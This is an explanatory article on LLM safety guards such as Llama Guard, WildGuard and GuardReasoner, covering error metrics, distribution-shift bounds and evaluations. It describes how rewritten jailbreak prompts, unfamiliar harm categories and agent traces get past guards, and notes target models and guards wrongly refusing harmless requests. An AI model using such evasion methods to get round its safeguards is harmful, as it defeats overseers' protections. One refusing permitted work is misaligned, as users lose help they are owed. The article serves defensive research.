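# Reasoning safeguards for language models and their robustness to adaptive attacks

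## What safeguards do and how their errors are counted

A safeguard, or guard, is a separate model that checks a language model's inputs and outputs and blocks any text that breaks a policy. The language model it protects is called the target model. The policy is a written list of what counts as unsafe, usually a set of categories such as violent content or help with planning crimes, with a few lines on what each category covers. Most guards output a verdict in a single pass. Since early 2025, researchers and companies have also been building reasoning guards, which write an analysis of the request, called the rationale, before giving a verdict. Writing the rationale takes extra time and computing power, and researchers disagree about its benefits.

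### One request through a guarded system

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard of that name, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to buy a tiger in America. The system first sends the question to the guard. Nothing in the policy forbids asking how to buy an animal, so the guard outputs "safe" and the system forwards the question to the target model. The target model replies that the user should steal a tiger from the zoo. The guard then runs again, on the question and reply together, and outputs "unsafe" with the code for criminal planning. The system withholds the reply and sends the user a stock refusal.

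*RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) writes both checks as one function, $y = G(S, x)$, where $S$ is the set of policies and $y$ is either safe or unsafe. The input $x$ is the prompt alone when the guard checks a prompt, and the prompt paired with the response when it checks a response. The guard needs the prompt to judge a response because an answer like "steal one" means very little without the question about the tiger.

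The two checks also need different rules. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard separate instructions for each role, observing that users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them. *ShieldGemma* (Google's ShieldGemma Team, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Its input policy covers requests that contain harmful content or try to elicit it, including requests that look harmless, while its output policy covers only what the target model wrote, with the request as context.

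Some guards also report whether the target model refused, which is a third kind of label. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). A correct answer and a misguided refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, so a harm label doesn't distinguish them. A developer who wants to know whether the target model refuses too much needs a separate refusal label.

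A jailbreak is an input that gets a protected system to produce what its policy forbids. In *SoK*, a survey of guards against jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guard passes the text as safe and the target model produces the forbidden content. An attack fails if the prompt gets past the guard but the target model refuses it.

### Why a model that already refuses gets a guard

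A guard can be useful even when developers have trained a chat model to refuse harmful requests, because good behaviour on ordinary requests is weak evidence about behaviour under attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures both. Testers run a set of plain safety prompts through a system to get a baseline, then transform the same prompts with known jailbreak techniques and run them again.

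The usual answer is defence in depth, which means stacking several imperfect protections. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announces a reasoning guard that anyone can download, describes input and output classifiers as an added layer around models already trained to respond safely. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

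If the target model complied with half of all attack prompts and the guard missed one in ten, only five attacks in a hundred would succeed, provided the two failures were unrelated. There is reason to doubt that they are, because a guard may well share blind spots with a target model from the same family. Meta built Llama Guard from Llama 2, for example, and Google built ShieldGemma from Gemma 2. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cautions that the effectiveness of safeguards becomes uncertain once models interact with other models, tools and people.

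Measured gains can still be large. Rao and colleagues report that adding WildGuard cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4% without making the system refuse benign users too often. The developers ran this test themselves, and their training data included more than 15,000 harmful prompts that they had rewritten with jailbreak tactics, so the guard would already have been trained on attacks in that style.

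A guard is also practical because a developer can replace or retune it without changing the target model's weights, which makes it much easier to give different customers different rules.

### Keyword lists, classifiers and language models as guards

The simplest guard is a keyword list, which flags any text containing listed words or patterns. Rao and colleagues tested one that detects refusals by looking for stock refusal phrases. It scored 71.0 on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, while WildGuard scored 92.8 and GPT-4 scored 98.1. A small classifier that other researchers had trained specifically to spot refusals scored 74.3, only slightly better than the list. Keyword matching takes little compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a text. Wang and colleagues note that it fails on attacks that do not fit the listed patterns.

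An encoder classifier is a small neural network that turns a whole text into a set of numbers and maps those numbers to a label. It does not generate text. Meta built Prompt Guard, for example, by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. LeanGuard, a more recent encoder guard, has 395 million parameters, while guards built on language models commonly have 7 or 8 billion.

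Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to output a label. Inan and colleagues built it by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on three quarters of a dataset of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model's input contains the policy categories, the conversation, an instruction to assess either the user or the chatbot, and the required output format. The model's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", the model then lists the codes of the violated categories on a new line.

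A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce next, so a single-word verdict comes with a score attached. For Llama Guard the score is the probability of the first token. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" to the question whether the text violates a policy, and Google's team turns the two likelihoods into one number:

$$s = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

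$LL$ is the log-likelihood of the token, and raising either of the settings $T$ and $\alpha$ pulls the score towards one half. The team's experiments used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, which reduces the formula to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has probability 0.6 and "No" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

A reasoning guard writes its rationale before giving a verdict. GuardReasoner (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. Zheng and colleagues describe the reasoning in their guard, RSafe, as "proactive", meaning that the guard checks a request against the policy instead of matching it to training examples. They illustrate this with a question about downloading Netflix shows without paying. A guard trained on violence and illegal tactics, but not copyright violations, has nothing similar to match and passes the question as safe.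 A guard that starts from a policy with a copyright clause can infer from "without paying" that the request breaches that clause.

Taking a policy as input and reasoning about it are separate features, but they are easy to confuse when comparing an old guard with a new one. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy text as input and learns the policy only from labelled examples. This is true of encoder classifiers, but Llama Guard takes the policy categories as input and still gives its verdict in one pass.

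### From moderation classifiers to reasoning guards

Guards developed from tools for moderating what people post online. Google's Perspective API, which dates from 2017, scores comments for toxicity. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, August 2022) described OpenAI's moderation system, a small GPT model with eight output heads, one for each category of undesired content. OpenAI's system did better than Perspective on test data that followed OpenAI's own definitions, but Perspective did better on four of the five categories in a dataset from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. Markov and colleagues found this unsurprising. The result is a reason for caution when a guard's developers report that it leads on their own test set.

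When Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard in December 2023, they listed four objections to using such tools with chatbots: the tools did not distinguish the user's text from the chatbot's, they enforced a fixed policy, customers could use them only through a paid interface and so could not fine-tune them, and they ran on small models. Llama Guard addressed all four, and its weights were free to download.

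Its successors addressed narrower gaps. In June 2024 Rao and colleagues found that open guards handled direct harmful requests reasonably well but struggled with adversarial ones, and they trained WildGuard on a new dataset with many examples of both. ShieldGemma followed in July 2024 in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Its developers criticized some existing guards for giving only a yes or a no, which doesn't let customers choose how strict the guard should be.

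The shift toward reasoning guards began in January 2025 with GuardReasoner. That same month, Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained on data generated from written rules. RSafe followed in June and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard in October. In 2026 the trend toward reasoning became less clear. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that LeanGuard, a small encoder, matches much larger reasoning guards with roughly a hundredth of the inference compute. *AdaGuard* (2026) trains a guard to reason only on requests that are hard to classify.

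### Counting errors

A guard can err by passing something unsafe or by flagging something safe. Every common measure weighs these two errors against each other, and the measure a paper reports can change which guard looks better.

This example assumes that 340 of 10,000 requests are unsafe, because Markov and colleagues found that about 3.4% of randomly sampled texts from OpenAI's traffic received at least one undesired label. The guard's results here are invented for illustration.

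| | Guard flags | Guard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 306 | 34 | 340 |
| Safe requests | 483 | 9,177 | 9,660 |

Recall is the share of unsafe inputs that the guard flags. The false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are unsafe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, and it is high only when both are high.

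All of these depend on the threshold, the score above which the system flags an input. The counts above belong to a low threshold. Suppose the developer raises it, so that the guard flags 255 unsafe requests and 97 safe ones:

| Measure | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 306 / 340 = 90.0% | 255 / 340 = 75.0% |
| False-positive rate | 483 / 9,660 = 5.0% | 97 / 9,660 = 1.0% |
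| Precision | 306 / 789 = 38.8% | 255 / 352 = 72.4% |
| F1 | 54.2% | 73.7% |

The higher threshold has a much better F1 score, but it lets through 51 more unsafe requests, and F1 doesn't account for how harmful those requests are. The developer should probably use the higher threshold if they are requests for rude jokes, but probably not if they are requests for help with a weapon.

Accuracy is an even worse measure. At the low threshold, the guard is right on 94.8% of requests, but a guard that never flagged anything would be right on 96.6%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their human labellers, because undesired texts were so rare that agreement on harmless ones dominated the results.

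Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of unsafe inputs. On a test set with 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe requests, the same guard at the low threshold still has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, but its precision rises to 94.7% and its F1 to 92.3%. Benchmarks tend to be closer to this mix than to that of real traffic (about 40% of the ShieldGemma test set is harmful), so a guard can have a high F1 in a paper even if most of its alarms in deployment are false.

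Published scores for the same guard can differ widely. Google's team reports an F1 of 70.4 for the smallest ShieldGemma on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Liu and colleagues report 6.9 for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. The two papers nearly agree on the 9-billion-parameter version, at 69.4 and 67.9. One plausible cause is the threshold. Google's team reported F1 at the best possible threshold. A guard that gives every input a low score can still rank inputs well, but it will flag almost nothing at a default threshold of 0.5. Different instructions to the guard could also explain the gap.

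Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get past the defence. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from the share that get past the guard alone, because the target model may still refuse. For the same attacks, the guard-only share is never lower than the attack success rate, and anyone comparing two papers has to check which one each reports.

### New inputs and deliberate attacks

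An in-distribution input resembles the guard's training data. For example, if a guard is trained on direct requests for help with violence, another such request is in-distribution.

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data did not cover. Zheng and colleagues name two kinds that matter for guards: harm categories and jailbreaks that are new to the guard.

A static attack set is a fixed collection of attack prompts written without regard to the guard under test. Researchers can use it to compare many guards on equal terms, but developers can train their guards on similar prompts.

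An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to a particular guard. A blocked attempt gives the attacker information for the next one, so the guard has to withstand a repeated search for inputs that get past it, not just a fixed list of attacks.

Most published scores come from fixed test sets. Liu and colleagues, for example, evaluated GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks. Five of these include adversarial prompts, and three of those five are parts of the WildGuard test set. Such results are evidence about whether a guard that reasons about a policy generalises better to out-of-distribution inputs than one that outputs a verdict directly, but they do not show whether any such advantage holds against an attacker who adapts.

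## Why filters trained on fixed data miss new inputs

Developers train a guard by collecting labelled examples and adjusting the model until it gets most of them right. Those examples are a sample from some distribution of inputs, $P$. If $f(x)$ is the correct label for an input $x$ and $h(x)$ is the guard's verdict, the goal of training is a low average error over $P$:

$$\varepsilon_P(h) = \Pr_{x \sim P}\,[\,h(x) \neq f(x)\,]$$

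Training algorithms can't minimise a count of errors directly, so developers use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which grows as the guard gives less probability to the correct label. Under both measures, each kind of input matters only in proportion to how common it is in $P$. Inputs that never occur in $P$ have no effect on training, so the guard's classification of them is a by-product of what it learned from other inputs.

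### How far the error can rise

Suppose that users send inputs from another distribution, $Q$, while the correct labelling rule $f$ stays the same. The guard's error on $Q$ then has an upper limit:

$$\varepsilon_Q(h) \le \varepsilon_P(h) + d_{TV}(P,Q), \qquad d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

The last term is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. To prove the bound, let $A$ be the set of inputs that the guard gets wrong. The guard's error is $P(A)$ on the old distribution and $Q(A)$ on the new one. These can't differ by more than the largest gap over all sets.

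This is a simple case of a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues, which *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) traces to papers from 2007 and 2010. The full theorem also lets the labelling rule change, and adds a term for how much the old and new rules disagree. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) states the full theorem with a factor of 2 on the distance, which the simple case doesn't need.

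An invented example shows how quickly the bound loosens. A developer tests a guard on a mix of 90% familiar inputs and 10% inputs of a new kind. The guard errs on 5% of the familiar inputs and 60% of the new ones, so its average error is $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 60\% = 10.5\%$. The table gives the same guard's average error as the share of new inputs rises.

| Share of new inputs | Distance from the tested mix | Upper bound on error | Actual error |
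|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 20.5% | 16.0% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 50.5% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 100.5% | 60.0% |

For someone who sends only the new kind of input, the guard's error rate is 60%, nearly six times the published average, and an attacker who adapts to the guard can search for the worst inputs within that kind. The bound of 100.5% is uninformative here because no guard can be wrong more than 100% of the time. The bound is also uninformative whenever $P$ and $Q$ barely overlap. The guard might still do well on $Q$, but its score on $P$ doesn't guarantee that.

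With text, a distance near 1 is easy to reach, because a change of format alone can produce strings that almost never occur in the training data. Ben-David and colleagues also proved a bound that uses a less demanding distance, which considers only the sets of inputs on which two models of the kind being trained could disagree. But *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* notes that both distances are hard to estimate. Developers therefore have to test guards on new inputs, and the results depend a good deal on how those inputs differ from the training data.

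### New harms, new wording and new settings

A guard's training can leave out a category of harm. Zheng and colleagues give an example from a public safety test set, in which a user plans to move into an abandoned ski resort lodge to avoid paying rent and asks how to do it safely and unnoticed. The test set labels this as criminal planning, but ShieldGemma-9B, which was trained on four categories (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), doesn't flag it.

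ShieldGemma's "safe" verdict is defensible under its own policy, since squatting in an empty building doesn't clearly fall under any of its four categories. The wording of the question is quite ordinary, but the labelling rule $f$, which the simple bound holds fixed, has changed. More examples of the same four categories wouldn't fix that. Zheng and colleagues use the case to argue for guards that reason about whatever categories the user supplies, and their guard RSafe beat ShieldGemma on a test set with unfamiliar categories.

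A filter can still catch harmful requests from a category missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard that was tested on four risk topics removed from its training data. On three of them it did about as well as a version trained on everything, but on copyright violations its accuracy fell to 62.2%. A plausible reason is that most harmful requests have something in common, such as an intention to hurt someone, while a request for a pirated film reads much like any other request for a film.

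Wording can also change while the harm stays the same. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 unsafe plain-English prompts with each of three published jailbreak techniques. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard blocked 72% of the original prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the rewritten sets. This test is the closest match to the bound's assumptions, because every rewritten prompt keeps the original's intent and therefore its label. With 100 prompts in each set, the percentages are rough, but a fall from 72% to 12% is far too large to be sampling noise.

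The third change is in the setting. Most guards learn from single prompts and responses, but language models increasingly work as agents, which call software tools over many steps. The record of an agent's run, called a trace, looks very different from a chat message. In the training data from *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the average user prompt is 53 tokens long and the average agent trace is 1,000. The unsafe part of a trace may be a single tool call in the middle.

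Pham and colleagues tested existing guards on ATBench, a benchmark of agent traces. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small guard from Alibaba, has an F1 of 85.2 on the prompts in the WildGuard test set but 9.8 on ATBench. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scores 7.3 on ATBench. Guards built for a special purpose vary widely outside it. DynaGuard-4B, which checks text against user-written policies, scores 60.5 on ATBench. PolicyGuard-4B, which detects violations of a stated policy in agent traces, scores 87.6 on its own benchmark but 7.1 on ATBench.

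One remedy is to train the guard on the same case in several formats, as UniGuard does. A language model rewrote 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as conversations, agent traces and multi-agent traces, which gave 8,482 training samples. UniGuard is Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B trained on these samples with an added contrastive loss, which pulls the guard's internal representations of the same case together across formats. It scores 66.4 on ATBench, almost level with the 66.5 of GPT-5.2, a far larger general-purpose model. On familiar prompts and responses, its F1 fell by only 0.35 points on average.

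Much of that gain seems to come from the data. When Pham and colleagues trained on the same samples with an ordinary classification loss and none of their additions, ATBench F1 still rose from 9.8 to 46.7. The samples included agent traces in a different format from ATBench's, so the result is evidence that a guard can transfer from one kind of trace to another, but not from chat to traces. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new harm domains, and they warn that synthetic traces may be simpler than real ones.

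UniGuard is also trained with a penalty for misplaced confidence, and a heavier one for overconfidence. This matters for new inputs because a deployed guard that decides the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person works only if its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. Pham and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ATBench, which was 49.2 percentage points for the original Qwen3Guard and 7.9 for UniGuard. They also set a confidence threshold meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases. On ATBench, UniGuard decided 73% of cases at its threshold, while a version trained without the penalty decided 34%.

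Larger guard models don't necessarily do better in new settings. *AgentHazard* (2026) is a benchmark of harmful computer tasks split into steps that each look harmless. No guard flagged more than 5% of tasks from the first step alone, which is reasonable because that step may contain nothing to flag. When shown every step, the best guard, Llama Guard 3, flagged 27.0%. Three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, all flagged between 15% and 17%. *AgentHazard* interprets this as a sign that the bottleneck is training data rather than capacity.

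### Ten guards on public and new prompts

A guard's score on a public benchmark will overstate its skill if its developers trained it on that benchmark or on text copied from it, a problem researchers call contamination. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts framed a request as professional work, such as academic research or corporate security. Young ran each guard once on each prompt and scored its verdict as right or wrong.

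The largest fall belongs to Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall accuracy of the ten. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones, a drop of 57.2 percentage points. Young's breakdown covers nine of the guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts:

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
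| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

A lower score on the new prompts doesn't always mean that a guard handles new inputs worse, because the two sets have different proportions of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. Over the whole test, Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones. A guard with those rates on every kind of prompt would score about 51% on the public set and 27% on the new one. The different mix could therefore account for nearly all of Llama Guard's 26-point fall.

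The same calculation accounts for only about 3 points of Qwen3Guard-8B's 57-point drop. Its recall on unsafe prompts fell from roughly 90% on the public set to at most 36% on the new one. That fall is too large to be explained by the 8.2-point margin of error that Young gives for the small new set.

Young suggests that IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, whose score fell by only 6.5 points, may suit deployments that expect new attacks. This seems doubtful because the guard wrongly blocked about a third of harmless prompts. Such errors barely lower its score on the new set, where a guard that flagged everything would score 93%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B also answered the prompt as a chatbot would, instead of classifying it, in 11.1% and 13.6% of cases respectively.

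Contamination may well explain some of Qwen3Guard's collapse. The largest public set consists of jailbreaks that people shared online in 2022 and 2023, long before Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, so there was plenty of time for them to end up in training data. But Young had no access to that data and concedes that contamination "cannot be definitively proven". The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style, and Young wrote them expecting certain styles to succeed, so a guard that had never seen either set might still do worse on the new one.

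Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One of the new prompts asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and the study counts a guard as wrong for passing it. Another comes from a customer who wants a refund after the deadline because of a death in the family, which few guards have a policy against. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled the prompts, but they could agree and still apply a different rule from the one the guards learned. The 57-point fall therefore reflects both new wording and a changed labelling rule, and possibly memorised test questions, but the study can't show how much each contributed.

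A cleaner test would keep a known dataset out of training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with 18 datasets and about 105,000 samples, training classifiers on all but one dataset and testing them on the one left out. This also guards against classifiers scoring well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without learning anything about harm. They could do so on an ordinary random split because eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts.

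### Updating a guard after deployment

Developers can update a guard as new threats appear, as they have always done with spam filters and antivirus software. AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues built with the toll-road operator Transurban, automates these updates. It is a small classifier based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters, that decides whether a prompt is safe and separately checks whether it is unfamiliar.

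The check for unfamiliarity uses the guard's internal representation of a prompt, a list of numbers $\phi(x)$. Yang and colleagues compute the average representation of the safe training prompts, $\mu_{\text{safe}}$, and of the unsafe ones, $\mu_{\text{unsafe}}$. For a new prompt they then measure the distance to the nearer average:

$$d(x) = \min_{c \,\in\, \{\text{safe},\,\text{unsafe}\}} \sqrt{(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

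This is the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the training prompts vary, so a deviation counts for more in directions where they vary little. In the best-performing setting, the system flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its distance exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts.

Each flagged prompt triggers a small update by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each update takes about 0.6 seconds.

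Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types, mixed with 954 ordinary prompts. It found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. They then updated the guard on detected jailbreaks one at a time and measured its recall on 50 others of the same type. The guard needed a median of 2 updates to reach its best recall, though the hardest type took 38. Llama Guard needed a median of 4 under the same procedure. When one copy of the guard was updated on all ten types in turn, it caught every held-out prompt of the current type by the end of each round. If the updates stopped as soon as recall reached 95%, the final average recall was 98% and the lowest was 86%.

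These are large improvements on the 12% to 50% that an unadapted Llama Guard scored on three of the same types. But the detector's training included 17,176 jailbreak prompts from another collection, which taught it to separate jailbreaks from ordinary text, so the ten types were less new to it than a future attack would be.

The precision figure also depends on about half the test prompts being jailbreaks. The reported numbers imply that the detector wrongly flags about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one request in a hundred were a new attack, only about 22% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks.

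An unfamiliar prompt is not necessarily unsafe. The detector could flag a harmless prompt, just as it would an attack, because the prompt is in a language that was rare in the guard's training data. Every prompt that Yang and colleagues used for updates was a known jailbreak, so the correct label was always "unsafe". In deployment, someone would have to check the label before each update, or the guard would learn to block harmless users whose prompts are unusual.

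Learning from new examples can also make a model forget old ones. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard's F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts was about 85, and it had changed by no more than 0.4 points during them. Retraining all of the guard's weights gave 80, which Yang and colleagues attribute to forgetting. But 640 of those prompts are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every prompt would score 80.3, if F1 treats "unsafe" as the positive class. The fully retrained guard may therefore have learned to flag nearly everything, and AdaptiveGuard scores only about five points more than a guard that does that. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the guard retains what it learned about earlier attack types, but they describe testing each type only after its own round of updates, which can't show whether later rounds erased that learning.

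Even harmless training data might weaken a guard. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) tests this by fine-tuning WildGuard, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard on 2,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, to imitate a developer who adapts a guard to a new domain with no bad intent.

Updating a filter doesn't protect against the first new input. AdaptiveGuard lets a prompt through if it passes the safety check, even when the detector flags it as unfamiliar, and updates only afterwards. With the 60% miss rate from the earlier example, the first attempt will probably succeed, and for a request about weapons, one success may be enough to cause harm. A developer could instead hold every unfamiliar prompt for review, but this would delay about 3.5% of ordinary requests and still miss unsafe prompts that look familiar. The question about the abandoned lodge is in everyday English, so a detector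 of unusual text would probably not flag it, and the guard would keep passing such questions until a person noticed the gap in the policy.

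## Training a guard to reason before it judges

A guard could in principle catch the abandoned lodge example by reasoning that moving into someone else's building without permission is trespassing and that many policies forbid help with crimes. But it would first have to learn to write such rationales, and Liu and colleagues found that public safety datasets contain human annotators' labels without the detailed reasoning behind them.

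Developers have dealt with this in two ways. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a rationale for each training example, then trained GuardReasoner to imitate those rationales. Zheng and colleagues instead had RSafe write its own rationales during training and rewarded it when its final verdict matched the label.

### GuardReasoner's 460,000 reasoning steps

GuardReasoner's training data come from four public datasets. For each example, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the user's prompt, the target model's response and the correct labels, and asked it to write out the reasoning behind those labels. The labels record whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep each reasoning step as small as possible, make the reasoning agree with the conclusion, and follow a fixed format.

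| Source dataset | Examples | Reasoning steps | Steps per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86,759 | 323,930 | 3.73 |
| BeaverTails | 27,186 | 90,553 | 3.33 |
| Aegis | 10,798 | 37,082 | 3.43 |
| ToxicChat | 2,801 | 9,094 | 3.25 |
| Total | 127,544 | 460,659 | 3.61 |

Because GPT-4o was given the labels, its rationales should nearly always end at the labelled verdict, so Liu and colleagues didn't have to filter out rationales that reached a different one. The drawback is that GPT-4o only had to justify a known answer, whereas GuardReasoner has to find the answer without a label in deployment, which is harder.

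Some of the labels are also doubtful. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check labels when they built the WildGuard data. On 500 items, GPT-4 matched the majority vote of human annotators for 92% of the prompt labels but only 82% of the response labels. Where a wrong label stayed in the data, GPT-4o had to generate reasoning to support it, and GuardReasoner then learned that reasoning along with the label.

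### Learning to imitate the rationales

Liu and colleagues trained three sizes of Llama model, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on these examples. The first stage is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a given text. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log P_\theta(R, Y \mid I, X, S)\big]$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $X$ the user's prompt, $S$ the target model's response, $R$ the rationale and $Y$ the labels. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the guard's weights. The loss falls as the guard gives more probability to GPT-4o's rationale followed by the correct labels.

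The logarithm splits into two parts:

$$\log P_\theta(R, Y \mid I, X, S) = \log P_\theta(R \mid I, X, S) + \log P_\theta(Y \mid R, I, X, S)$$

The training loss depends mostly on the wording of the rationale. GuardReasoner-8B writes about 260 tokens per query, while a version that Liu and colleagues trained only on labels writes about 17, so the labels make up roughly 7% of the text used to compute the loss. A guard can therefore lower its loss a good deal by matching GPT-4o's wording more closely, without getting any more verdicts right.

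Predicting the labels from the rationale is probably the easy part, because GPT-4o's reasoning nearly always implies the label that follows it. If so, most of the guard's errors after this stage should begin in the rationale, for example when the guard describes a harmful request as neutral.

### Choosing hard samples

The second stage focuses on examples near the guard's decision boundary. Liu and colleagues ran the fine-tuned guard several times on each training example, sampling with enough randomness for the outputs to differ. They kept an example as a hard sample if some outputs were correct and others incorrect.

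This rule drops the examples that the guard always gets right, because it has little left to learn from them. It also drops those that the guard always gets wrong, because they provide no correct output for it to learn from. Some of these will be mislabelled, and dropping them does no harm, but others will be the requests that the guard most needs to learn from.

To find a wider range of hard samples, Liu and colleagues trained three more guards on different parts of the data and added the examples for which those guards produced both correct and incorrect outputs. This gave about 23,000 pairs of outputs for the 1-billion-parameter model, 14,000 for the 3-billion and 15,000 for the 8-billion. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect output for the same example, both picked at random.

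The guard then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. Writing $+$ for the correct output and $-$ for the incorrect one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HS-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\alpha \log \sigma(A - B)\big]$$

$$A = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(R^+, Y^+ \mid I, X, S)}{P_{\text{ref}}(R^+, Y^+ \mid I, X, S)}, \qquad B = \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(R^-, Y^- \mid I, X, S)}{P_{\text{ref}}(R^-, Y^- \mid I, X, S)}$$

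$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the guard from before this stage. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. $A$ measures how much more likely the correct output has become since the stage began, and $B$ does the same for the incorrect output.

At the start of training, $A$ and $B$ are both zero, so $\sigma(A - B)$ is 0.5 and the loss, with $\alpha = 1$, is 0.693. Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01. If training raises the log-probability of the correct output by 20 and lowers that of the incorrect output by 20, $A - B$ becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to 0.513. Over 260 tokens, a change of 20 averages less than 0.1 per token.

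The weight $\alpha$ gives more influence to examples that the guard usually gets wrong:

$$\alpha = 1 + \text{Norm}(k_{\text{incorrect}} - k_{\text{correct}},\ \gamma)$$

Here $k_{\text{incorrect}}$ and $k_{\text{correct}}$ count the guard's incorrect and correct outputs for an example, and Norm rescales the difference to lie between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ set to 0.2, all weights lie between 0.8 and 1.2. If the rescaling is linear, an example with three wrong outputs out of four gets a weight of 1.1, and one with a single wrong output gets 0.9. These differences are small, so the choice of which examples to include probably matters more than the weighting.

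Liu and colleagues also mixed the first stage's loss into the second stage's to keep the model from collapsing. Neither stage checks whether a rationale is sound, so an output that reaches the right verdict through bad reasoning still counts as preferred in its entirety.

### What each stage added

Liu and colleagues compared GuardReasoner with versions that skip parts of the training. The scores here are F1, averaged over the three tasks of detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals:

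| Training | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only, WildGuard data | 74.32 | 73.61 | 78.89 |
| Labels only, all four datasets | 74.71 | 72.74 | 67.48 |
| Rationales and labels | 81.01 | 81.94 | 83.34 |
| The same, then DPO on the guard's own hard samples | 81.53 | 82.15 | 83.59 |
| The same, then DPO on the wider set of hard samples | 81.98 | 82.61 | 84.04 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from imitating the rationales. DPO on the wider set adds 0.7 to 1.0 points. On the smallest model, DPO raised refusal detection from 85.99 to 88.97 but lowered harmful-prompt detection from 78.57 to 77.18, which is a poor trade for a guard meant mainly to block harmful prompts.

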